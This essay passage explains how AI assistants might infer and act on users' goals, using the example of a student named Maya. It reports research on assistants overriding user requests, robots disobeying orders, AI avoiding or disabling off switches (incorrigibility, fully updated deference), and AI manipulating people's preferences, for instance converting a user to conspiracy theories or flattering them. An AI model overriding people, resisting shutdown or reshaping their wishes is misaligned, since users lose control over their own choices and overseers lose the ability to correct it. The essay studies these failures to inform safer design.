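The results didn't even transfer well between language models. When three other models played the same roles, the original classifiers identified motivations only 59% to 64% of the time and belief systems 11% to 22% of the time. People probably differ from a language model more than these models differ from one another. A classifier trained on people might do better, but its designers would first need another way to learn those people's goals.

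### Why most alarms can be wrong

The classifier for belief systems also overused the label "true neutral". It gave that label to 16% of characters when only 11% were true neutral, and only 23% of those labels were correct. An assistant that looks for abandoned goals could also produce many false positives, even if it were far more accurate, because at any given time most people probably haven't abandoned their stated goal.

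Suppose that 5% of users have truly abandoned a stated goal, and that a detector is right about 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has abandoned the goal | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Still holds the goal | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32%, are correct. The detector errs at the same rate in both groups, but the group that still holds the goal is 19 times as large. If the assistant acted on every alarm, about two-thirds of the people affected would still want what they had asked for.

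Overall accuracy does not show this. A detector that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be correct for 95% of users, which is better than 90%. Finding all 50 people who have given up would raise the share of correct alarms to only 34%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 49%.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on who the detector monitors. If 20% of users had abandoned their goal, as in the group of 100 people who made Maya's request, 69% of alarms would be correct. But measuring the real percentage requires the same ground truth that is missing. A law school can count the students who withdraw, but some of them still want to qualify and have run out of money, while other students have given up but remain enrolled.

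### A test protocol

No single test settles what Maya wants, but a designer can make it much harder for a bad estimate to pass. The main step is to find situations in which the competing explanations predict different things:

| What happens | If she fears the exam | If she is exhausted | If she no longer wants to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a week off work | Studies about as much as before | Studies more | Studies about as much as before |
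| She learns that she can resit | Studies more | Studies about as much as before | Studies about as much as before |
| The deadline to pay for next year's course arrives | May delay, then pays | Pays, perhaps for a slower timetable | Lets it pass |

A full test would then go like this:

1. State the predictions in advance, with a probability and a date for each, and say what would count as a failure. Otherwise the assistant can explain whatever happens. If Maya studies more after learning about resits, it could say that she was afraid, and if she doesn't, that she was too afraid for the news to help.
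2. Compare the results with a generic guess. For predictions, this could be that Maya will carry on studying four evenings in ten, or that she will do what the average student does. For statements about her, it could be statements written for another student. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a similar control for self-reports, in which a stockbroker's account of his own judgements has to predict them better than his account of a colleague's would.
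3. Score the assistant on cases where the explanations disagree. It deserves no credit for predicting another evening at the piano, which fits all three. The third explanation also needs a test of its own, such as the payment deadline, or it will win by default whenever the other two fail.
4. Check calibration across many users. Of the people to whom the assistant gives a 70% chance of paying, about 70% should pay. Calibration isn't enough, however. If 5% of users abandon a goal, an assistant that gives everyone a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated and can't tell anyone apart. It must also give higher probabilities to the people who do abandon their goals.
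5. Report the results separately for people unlike the training group, such as students who work night shifts or read printed textbooks. If the assistant is right about 90% of the 900 users who resemble that group and 60% of the 100 who don't, its overall accuracy is 87%, which looks fine. Results for each kind of goal need separating too. When Starace and Soule tried their classifiers on other language models, they could still recognise characters who wanted wealth, but largely failed to recognise those who wanted safety.

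## Deciding whether to obey, ask or override

Even a well-tested estimate of what Maya wants is uncertain, and the assistant still has to decide how to act on it. It can obey her request, ask her what she wants, or override her and cancel the course.

The best-known argument for asking comes from assistance games. In these, the machine and the person are both scored by the person's reward function, which the machine can't see and has to learn about from what the person does. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist most closely associated with this approach, bases it on three principles, listed in Quanta Magazine: the machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and learn about them ultimately from human behaviour. Most of the games are simple abstractions, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a system called AssistanceZero that helped effectively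 in the video game Minecraft, where the player could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

### Why an uncertain machine gains by asking

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a machine three options. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Let *U* be the plan's value to the person, which may be positive or negative. The options are then worth:

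- Acting at once: the average of *U*
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting for a person who never errs: the average of max(*U*, 0), because the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad

Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. If the plan could turn out either well or badly, waiting is strictly better. In Quanta's example, a robot is considering booking a woman an expensive hotel room, whose value to her could be anywhere from −40 to +60, with an average of 10. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking her first is worth 18 on average.

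Suppose that cancelling Maya's enrolment is worth +10 if she wants to leave and −30 if she doesn't, and that doing nothing is worth 0. With *β* at 1, her ten evenings gave a 65% probability that she no longer wants to qualify, so cancelling without asking is worth 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −4. If she always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, because she would stop every unwanted cancellation. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.65 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.35 × 0.1 × 30 = 4.8.

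| Probability that she wants to leave | Cancel without asking | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −22 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 65% | −4 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 7.2 | 9.3 | 8.16 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.88 |

If Maya never errs, the assistant should ask her in every row. If she sometimes errs, it should ask only when the probability is between 25% and about 96%. Below that range, it should leave the course alone, because her occasional mistaken "yes" would do more harm than asking would do good. Above that range, it should cancel without asking. The argument for deference therefore fails when the assistant is confident.

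Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. A machine that is certain what a person wants will wait for that person only if the person is perfectly rational. They think this is sometimes as it should be, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the machine's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that the gain from waiting is

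*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *r* is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, on average, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The case for waiting is stronger when the machine is more uncertain. It is weaker when the person is erratic, because their decisions depend less on whether the plan is good. A designer can't fix this by making the machine permanently unsure of everything, since it would then be too cautious to be useful.

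The calculation also assumes Maya's question has an answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If Maya hasn't decided, the game would still treat her reply as either correct or mistaken.

### When the confidence is misplaced

If Maya kept up the same pattern for 30 evenings, the Boltzmann rule with *β* at 1 would raise the probability that she wants to leave from 65% to 99%. The assistant would then cancel her enrolment, expecting a gain of 9.6. But if, as before, fear and exhaustion stop students from studying as often as indifference does, the probability is still 20% and the expected value of cancelling is −22.

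By cancelling instead of asking, the assistant gains 0.72 if its rationality model is right and loses about 21 if it is wrong in this way. Asking is therefore better if the chance of such an error is more than about 3%, and a designer is unlikely to understand Maya's lapses well enough to be confident that the chance is lower.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how errors in a robot's model affect its obedience. At each step, a person gives the robot an order, which it may ignore. The researchers proved that a robot that infers the person's preferences from the orders, using the right model, does better than one that always obeys, unless the person is perfectly rational. To do better, the robot must sometimes disobey, and it eventually follows only the orders that are best for the person.

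In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the blindly obedient one. If Maya's assistant considers her income and enjoyment but not her wish to please her father, it may mistake a sensible request for a lapse.

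Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period as a safeguard. The robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether its model of the person's preferences can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

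Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is less willing to let obedience depend on the robot's model. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. In his example, a programming error has a 10% chance of reversing a sign in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases, the robot evaluates an action as a gain of 54 when it is really a loss of 50 for the person, and takes it whatever the person says. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot treats the command as information about what the person wants, and the action scores best under its faulty reward function whatever it learns. These cases arise only 5% of the time, but they lower the person's expected reward by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

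If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can come out ahead, with an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot may have a reason to avoid any situation where the command would work. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it. He also shows that the trial period can fail, because a robot that can't tell two actions apart may seem to predict the person's orders perfectly and still take the wrong action.

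### Fully updated deference

Even an assistant with no programming errors might stop deferring, because it can also learn what people want without asking them. Suppose Maya's assistant expects to work out what she wants by reading her messages for another year. Once it has done so, her answer would add nothing, and it would have no reason to wait for it. If the assistant foresees this, it may already prefer to keep its access to her messages rather than let her switch it off.

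This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the difficulty. In their game, the machine can learn about the person's goal only from the person's decision about the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

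One reply is that an AI that has truly learned what a person wants doesn't need correcting. The danger arises only if it has become certain of something false, and then the fault lies in its starting assumptions, not in assistance games as such. That seems right, but it isn't very reassuring, because people want an off switch precisely for the case where the AI's assumptions are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that more data won't necessarily correct those assumptions.

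Another reply is that complete certainty is a long way off, and that until then an AI will have enough doubt to keep listening. This may hold for a well-calibrated system, but it wouldn't have protected Maya, whose assistant became 99% sure after only 30 evenings.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* proposes another approach, in which an AI treats its formula for working out what people want as possibly wrong and therefore lets people correct it. The difficulty is expressing this doubt so that the AI doesn't average over it like any other uncertainty, and the article acknowledges that the idea is hard to formalise.

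### Deference as a fixed rule

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a system that defers to the person without relying on doubt. It has five objectives, in order of priority: wait for the person's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. Nayebi sets the weights so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait. Maya's assistant would therefore ask her even when it was 99% sure. By the assistant's own figures, asking would be 0.72 worse than acting, which is small compared with the loss of 21 it guards against.

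A system can defer to a person every time and still do harm on average, because, as Nayebi proves, obedience and benefit are logically independent. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume, among other things, that the person always stops the system when stopping is the better choice given what they know. Maya doesn't always do so, and in the first row of the table her mistakes make asking slightly worse than doing nothing. An assistant that must wait for her answer could also try to change it without telling her anything false.

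A fixed rule needs exceptions too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the aim relative to particular circumstances, because the way an AI should respond to a shutdown request may depend on the situation. The toddler's car is an obvious exception, but the AI must judge whether each exception applies, and it can judge wrongly.

### Asking a question the person can answer

Maya can't give a useful answer if the assistant knows something important that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that is about to run code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer has the old or new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. On the wrong system, old code fails harmlessly but new code crashes the computer. The pair does best when the assistant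 runs old code without asking and asks before running new code. This strategy scores 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if the assistant always asks.

So an assistant with private information may do better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving the decision to the user. In Maya's case, the assistant should tell her about resits and the refund deadline before asking whether she wants to leave.

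The assistant also has to choose what to ask about. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) is about finding wishes that people leave out because they think they will come true anyway. In its example, a tourist asks a robot for a route to a museum. She also wants to see the city centre, but doesn't mention it because she thinks every route crosses the river and goes through the centre. The robot knows about the metro and plans a route that misses the centre.

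Their method assumes that the robot has a set of possible accounts of what the user believes. It then works like this:

1. For each account, find the *bottlenecks*, the points that the user would think every successful plan must pass through. These are the candidates for unstated wishes.
2. Work out which combinations of bottlenecks the robot can actually achieve.
3. Ask first about any bottleneck that the robot can't reach under any plan. It will need those answers sooner or later.
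4. Among the rest, choose the question that minimises the expected number of further questions.
5. Stop as soon as one plan satisfies every wish that is still possible, or it is clear that no plan will do.

The last step saves the most trouble because, as with the robot making tea, the AI needn't ask about a wish that the plan will satisfy anyway. For example, Maya might assume that every law course involves classes with other students, and so never mention that she likes the company. Her assistant should ask whether she minds studying alone before it recommends a faster course without classes, but it needn't ask if the faster course has them too.

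On simulated grids of 64 squares, the method needed an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In one of the four kinds of environment, it saved no questions. It also took more than five minutes to narrow down the candidates on these small grids, so it would need to be much faster to help with anything as complicated as Maya's life.

Tulli and colleagues then showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single targeted question and one that asked about everything, and 68.5% said they would buy the first. The preference was clear when the robot was a tour guide and the thorough version asked 22 questions. When it was an office assistant and the thorough version asked only five, the result could have been due to chance. The method assumes that people always answer correctly, but the participants' answers matched the best plan only 68.1% of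 the time, so a 10% error rate for Maya may be too low.

### The cost of asking too often

Garber and colleagues note that the original off-switch result holds only if giving feedback places no burden on the person. In practice, every question interrupts someone. At 65%, asking Maya about her enrolment is worth 4.8 more than doing nothing, so the assistant should ask unless the interruption would outweigh that gain. If the decision were only about moving a reminder, with stakes a hundredth as large, the gain would be 0.048 and the question probably wouldn't be worth her attention. The kitchen robot described earlier compared its uncertainty with the disruption of asking, but an assistant should also consider the stakes.

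Frequent questions can also make the answers worse, because someone who sees a dozen confirmation boxes a day may stop reading them. If this raised Maya's error rate from 10% to 40%, asking about the course would be worth −0.3, and the assistant would do better to leave her enrolment alone.

The designer can choose which mistakes to make harder. Suppose the assistant requires Maya to type the name of the course before it cancels, and this cuts mistaken approvals from 10% to 1% but leads her to abandon 20% of the cancellations she wants. Asking would then be worth 5.1 instead of 4.8, even though she misses more of the cancellations she wants, because an unwanted cancellation is three times as bad as a missed one.

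### Deciding for someone who can't answer

A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, as an assistant can ask Maya, so the doctor usually turns to a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this *substituted judgement*. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that compared people's treatment choices in hypothetical scenarios with their surrogates' predictions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

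This result suggests that Maya's goals will be hard to infer from her messages, since many of the surrogates had known the patient for decades. However, the scenarios were hypothetical and patients' own answers change over time, so even a perfect surrogate would have scored below 100%.

In 2007, the same three researchers found that a simple rule based on what most people want predicted patients' choices about as well as their relatives did. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed adapting a language model to each patient's writing and past medical decisions.

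Evidence for such systems is still limited. In a 2024 test by Nolan, Balch and colleagues, language models recommended treatment for 50 invented patients, using descriptions of each patient's values. On average, experts rated the recommendations 3.58 out of 5 for how well they reflected those values. This shows that a model can apply written values moderately well, but not that it can discover what a real patient wants.

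The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raised a concern besides accuracy. He compared predictions based on similar patients to "naked statistical evidence", which courts are reluctant to rely on when deciding whether a particular person is guilty. Maya's assistant started with this kind of evidence when it assumed that 80% of people who made her request wanted to qualify. A predictor trained on a patient's own words avoids some of this objection, but it requires access to a lot of private material.

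*Advance directives* let people record their wishes while they still can. Only about a third of American adults have one, and nobody can foresee every treatment they might need. Directives can also conflict with what a patient seems to want later. Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow a directive that refuses treatment even if the patient now has dementia and is content. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should give weight to the patient's present interests. Maya's original request is a little like a directive, but she can still revise it.

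Disability law offers an alternative to choosing for people. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to support them in using it. In *supported decision-making*, a helper explains the options and may help to communicate the decision, but the person makes it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention called for supported decision-making to replace systems in which someone else decides. Where nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee favours the best interpretation of their will and preferences over a judgement of their best interests. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues objected in 2015 that some people in a severe mental health crisis can't decide even with support, and that refusing to decide for them could deny them treatment.

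An assistant that supported Maya in this sense would explain the refund date, the resits and the slower timetable, and help her think them through if she wanted.

### When overriding someone is held to be justified

Overriding people for their own good is called *paternalism*. John Stuart Mill, who generally opposed it, allowed that a passer-by might seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him serves his wishes. If he understood the risk and still wanted to cross, Mill would leave the choice to him.

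The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this kind of intervention *soft* paternalism. It applies only when a choice isn't fully voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed, delirious or very young. Most philosophers accept some version of it. *Hard* paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices. Sarah Conly defends it in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people are often so bad at pursuing their own ends that a ban on cigarettes, for example, would serve those ends better than freedom does. Seana Shiffrin objects that it is disrespectful to replace another person's judgement with one's own on a matter that is properly theirs, even if doing so benefits them.

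Conly's argument resembles the case for letting an AI revise a person's goals. Both have the weakness that whoever intervenes has to know what the person's ends are. It may be fairly safe to assume that smokers want to quit, since many say so, but Maya has never said that she wants to leave the course.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, propose that an AI system counts as assisting people only if it helps them advance the plans that matter to them. Producing some benefit is not enough. They also reject the idea that every part of a person's life can be valued on a single scale. On their view, assigning +10 and −30 to Maya's enrolment already assumes too much, because it implies that a large enough benefit could outweigh her control over her own career.

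People who accept paternalism in medicine and law usually do so only when the harm is serious, the person is unable to make the decision at the time, and no milder step would be enough. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity. By these standards, the assistant wouldn't be justified in cancelling Maya's course, because she is a competent adult and it can ask her.

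Her case might be closer to Mill's bridge example if she told the assistant at midnight to withdraw her, expecting to get her fee back and not knowing that the refund period had ended that afternoon. The assistant could reasonably delay the withdrawal long enough to tell her about the missed deadline. If she still wanted to withdraw, it should do as she asked.

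## Choosing an objective when the person's goals can change

Asking Maya before cancelling her course protects her only if the assistant doesn't influence her wishes before she answers. With a 65% chance that she wanted to leave, asking was worth 6.5 if she always answered correctly. If the assistant first spends a week persuading her to give up law, she will certainly say yes, and the cancellation will be worth 10 by her new wishes. The assistant would then score 3.5 more than by simply asking, while still obeying her throughout.

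The earlier calculation treated what Maya wants as fixed. If the assistant can change it, the designer has to decide whether to score the result by what she wanted when she made the request, what she wanted when she answered the question, or what some other version of her wants.

### A model in which the person changes

AI researchers usually describe a decision problem as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the odds that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their *dynamic-reward* version keeps track of two things at each step:

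- *s*, the state of the world
- *θ* (theta), the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions

Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the AI's action affects both the next *s* and the next *θ*. Carroll and colleagues include both goals and inner states in *θ* because current methods of learning a reward function can't reliably separate them. So if Maya stops dreading the exam because she has learned about resits, her *θ* has changed even though her goal hasn't.

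Two reward functions can assign different values to the same event. In one of the researchers' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

People's goals also change without any help from an AI, so the model needs a baseline. It compares each policy with a system that always does nothing. A policy *influences* the person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they will pass through:

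P(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, … | policy) ≠ P(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, … | doing nothing)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best under it changes how the person would otherwise have developed. This includes changes that are side effects, so an objective can create an influence incentive even if it doesn't refer to the person.

Influence in this sense isn't necessarily bad. If 20% of students like Maya would give up within a year without an assistant, and only 15% give up when an assistant tells them about resits, the assistant has influenced them. The baseline can be hard to define. "Doing nothing" might mean that Maya never installed the assistant, or that it goes silent tomorrow and all the invitations it used to decline start reaching her. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is a problem in practice, and say that designers should be more cautious when the baseline is unclear.

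Writing one reward function that takes *θ* as an input doesn't avoid the problem, because we still have to say how *θ* should affect the score. The most natural answer is to judge each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, but this has problems of its own. The researchers also prove that, conversely, once a designer has chosen how to score a whole history, an ordinary decision process whose state includes the history can represent that choice. The formalism can therefore represent changing goals, but the designer still has to choose between them.

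### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the AI then leaves him alone. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his altered ones. Suppose also that the original Bob values being left alone at 10 per step.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Expose him every time, judged moment by moment | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by the final Bob |
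|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If each moment is judged by Bob's preferences at that moment, only the first exposure counts against the AI, because Bob likes what he sees by the second. With three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the person's preferences when they click.

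If conversion horrified Bob, he might rate it far below −100, low enough to outweigh any number of later pleasures. But the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the ratings also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute.

An AI can influence a person's goals without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game in which each dish takes three onions and one plate, and a player comes to enjoy whichever job they do. If the player starts out enjoying only the plates, a robot can block the way to the plates until the player switches to onions. There are three onions to enjoy for every plate, so the player's total enjoyment goes up. Maya's assistant could do something similar by repeatedly scheduling her free time for hours when the library is shut.

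### The reluctant poet

An AI that judges everything by a person's original preferences can lock those preferences in, a problem Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. This objective protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he loses interest. Asking Bob again later may not help, because once converted he would ask to stay as he is. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that served only its user's initial preferences could encourage the unhealthy habits of thought that brought them to therapy.

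Serving a person's initial goal can also turn them into someone who rejects it. The researchers adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 to him. An assistant that serves the original Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there, because the original Derek thought a poet's life was worth having however unhappy it made him.

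In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his initial goal will make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but his daily score falls from −1 to −5 because he is anxious and still disappointed in himself. An assistant could do the same to Maya by exaggerating the failure rate until she studied as often as she had once hoped to.

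### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an AI when the person can change:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Any change that later satisfaction pays for | Converts Bob, given three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any change that the final person approves of | Converts Bob even in a single step, because the AI creates its own judge |
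| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever that person wanted, however much they come to hate it | Locks in old preferences, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have been at each moment without the AI | Whatever that person would have wanted | Gives up on helping people develop better goals than they would have had anyway, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
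| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment | Only help that leaves their goals to develop as they would have without the AI | Often leaves nothing but inaction, and rules out teaching that changes goals |
| Myopic reward | The person now, considering only the next step | Anything with immediate appeal | Serves clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Whatever that version wants | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still turn the person into someone else |
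| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Only what no version considers worse than inaction | Often leaves nothing but inaction |

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, because it favours an idealised version of the person. The usual method of training chatbots resembles final reward. People compare finished answers, and training favours the ones they prefer, so it can reward a model for flattering them or hiding information from them. The researchers acknowledge that the resemblance is loose, but it fits the flattery seen in chatbots.

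The researchers find the best policy under each objective in their examples. In the clickbait example, misleading headlines are more rewarding at first but leave the reader disillusioned. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. The table leaves out privileged reward because the best policy under it depends on which version the designer chooses.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | The news reader |
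|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Real news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, but stops at the last step | Real news |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Real news |
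| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Real news |

Under final reward, the AI presumably stops pushing Derek at the last step so that he admires poets again when his final goals are used to judge the outcome. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD lead to no obvious mistakes here, but only because doing nothing, or continuing with ordinary news, is acceptable in all three cases.

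It isn't always acceptable. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she is glad of the nudges, and wants them even for times when she is tired. The researchers give Diana exactly the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule that considers only the numbers can do both. (Others would say that the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone, which is also reasonable.)

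A defender of such rules could say that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. That is true, but the designer then has to identify the difference and measure it. Bob and Diana both come to like something they disliked, so the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the change happens or in whether the new preference is worth having.

### Why a shorter planning horizon is no general cure

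An AI that optimises real-time reward converts Bob only when it plans at least three steps ahead, so we might try to prevent influence by shortening how far ahead AI systems plan. This works for some kinds of influence. For example, if talking Maya out of the law would take ten conversations, an assistant that plans only five ahead can't carry out the whole plan.

A short planning horizon can also remove an assistant's incentive to influence the person's goals. Suppose that each week on the course is worth 2 to Maya, counting her satisfaction minus her dread. Talking her out of it would cause one miserable week, worth −10, but each later week of playing the piano without guilt would be worth 5 by her new preferences. Over four weeks, changing her mind scores −10 + 3 × 5 = 5, and leaving her alone scores 8. Over a 12-week term, changing her mind scores 45 and leaving her alone scores 24. An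 assistant with real-time reward would therefore leave her goal alone if it planned four weeks ahead, but talk her out of it if it planned a term ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can change only once, irreversibly and predictably. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. In Maya's case, the average is 5 after the change and 2 without it.

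But some influence brings an immediate reward and does its harm later, and a short horizon favours this kind. Clickbait is the best choice for a system optimised only for the next click. A system with a longer horizon can account for the reader's loss of trust, and the researchers note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. An assistant optimised only for Maya's mood tonight might suggest the piano every evening, until she was so far behind that she came to think of herself as someone who doesn't finish things.

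Designers therefore have to consider each kind of influence separately. In some artificial cases, as the planning horizon grows, the best policy can switch any number of times between influencing the person and leaving them alone. It also isn't always obvious how far ahead a system is planning.

### When every possible self has a veto

ParetoUD requires the AI's policy to be both *unambiguously desirable* and *Pareto efficient*. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It is Pareto efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy is better for one version without being worse for another. The AI may therefore influence the person as long as no version of the person that could come about would object.

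Doing nothing always passes, and it may be the only policy that does. The original Bob vetoes conspiracy theories and the tired Diana vetoes nudges, so the AI leaves both of them alone. Maya's assistant could be blocked even from opening the right chapter for her. If she could become someone who never wanted to see a law book again, that Maya might find it slightly annoying, which would be enough for a veto.

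Every version of Maya that some policy could produce also has a veto, even if that version is unlikely or the AI would have to behave badly to produce it. A more persuasive assistant could turn her into more kinds of people, and each of them would have to approve of its plans. So under this rule, an assistant that is better at changing people may be allowed to do less, even if it doesn't plan to change Maya.

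Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only option that passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This makes sense for a recommender that promotes conspiracy theories, but less so for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use in order to change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between being very cautious and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose goals change, even without a theory of how to do it.

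The examples are tiny and assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each one turns into another. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. The model also can't directly represent a person's preferences about how their own goals change. Maya might be happy to lose interest in the law after a term of contract cases but furious to lose it because of her assistant's remarks, even if she ended up equally content either way.

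### What separates counsel from manipulation

Telling Maya that she can resit the exam seems like counsel, while spending a week remarking on how hard it is seems like manipulation. Yet both could change what she wants using only true statements. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews attempts to define the difference. He works on the safety of future AI modelled on the human brain, and he wants a definition precise enough to build into its motives.

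In 2024, Max Harms proposed penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He offered this only as a stopgap, admitting that it would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that the penalty was worse than Harms thought, because learning a plain fact can change what someone wants.

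Harms replied that he meant only what people want for its own sake. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plans, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs to make him care more about them. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his criticism. The distinction helps in Maya's case because news about resits changes her expectations, not her values. But to apply it, the assistant has to know whether she wants to be a lawyer for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as independence. If it is only a means, the assistant could talk her out of becoming a lawyer without changing her values.

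**One proposal is to compare Maya with an ideally reflective version of herself.** An AI gives counsel if it moves her towards what she would conclude with unlimited time to think in good conditions, and manipulates her if it moves her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doubts that reflection would always lead to a definite result, or one that we would like. A person with infinite time to think might go mad. He also has no idea how to train an AI to have such an abstract aim. The test also depends only on the conclusion she reaches, so if Maya would eventually have decided to leave, a lie that got her to decide sooner would count as counsel.

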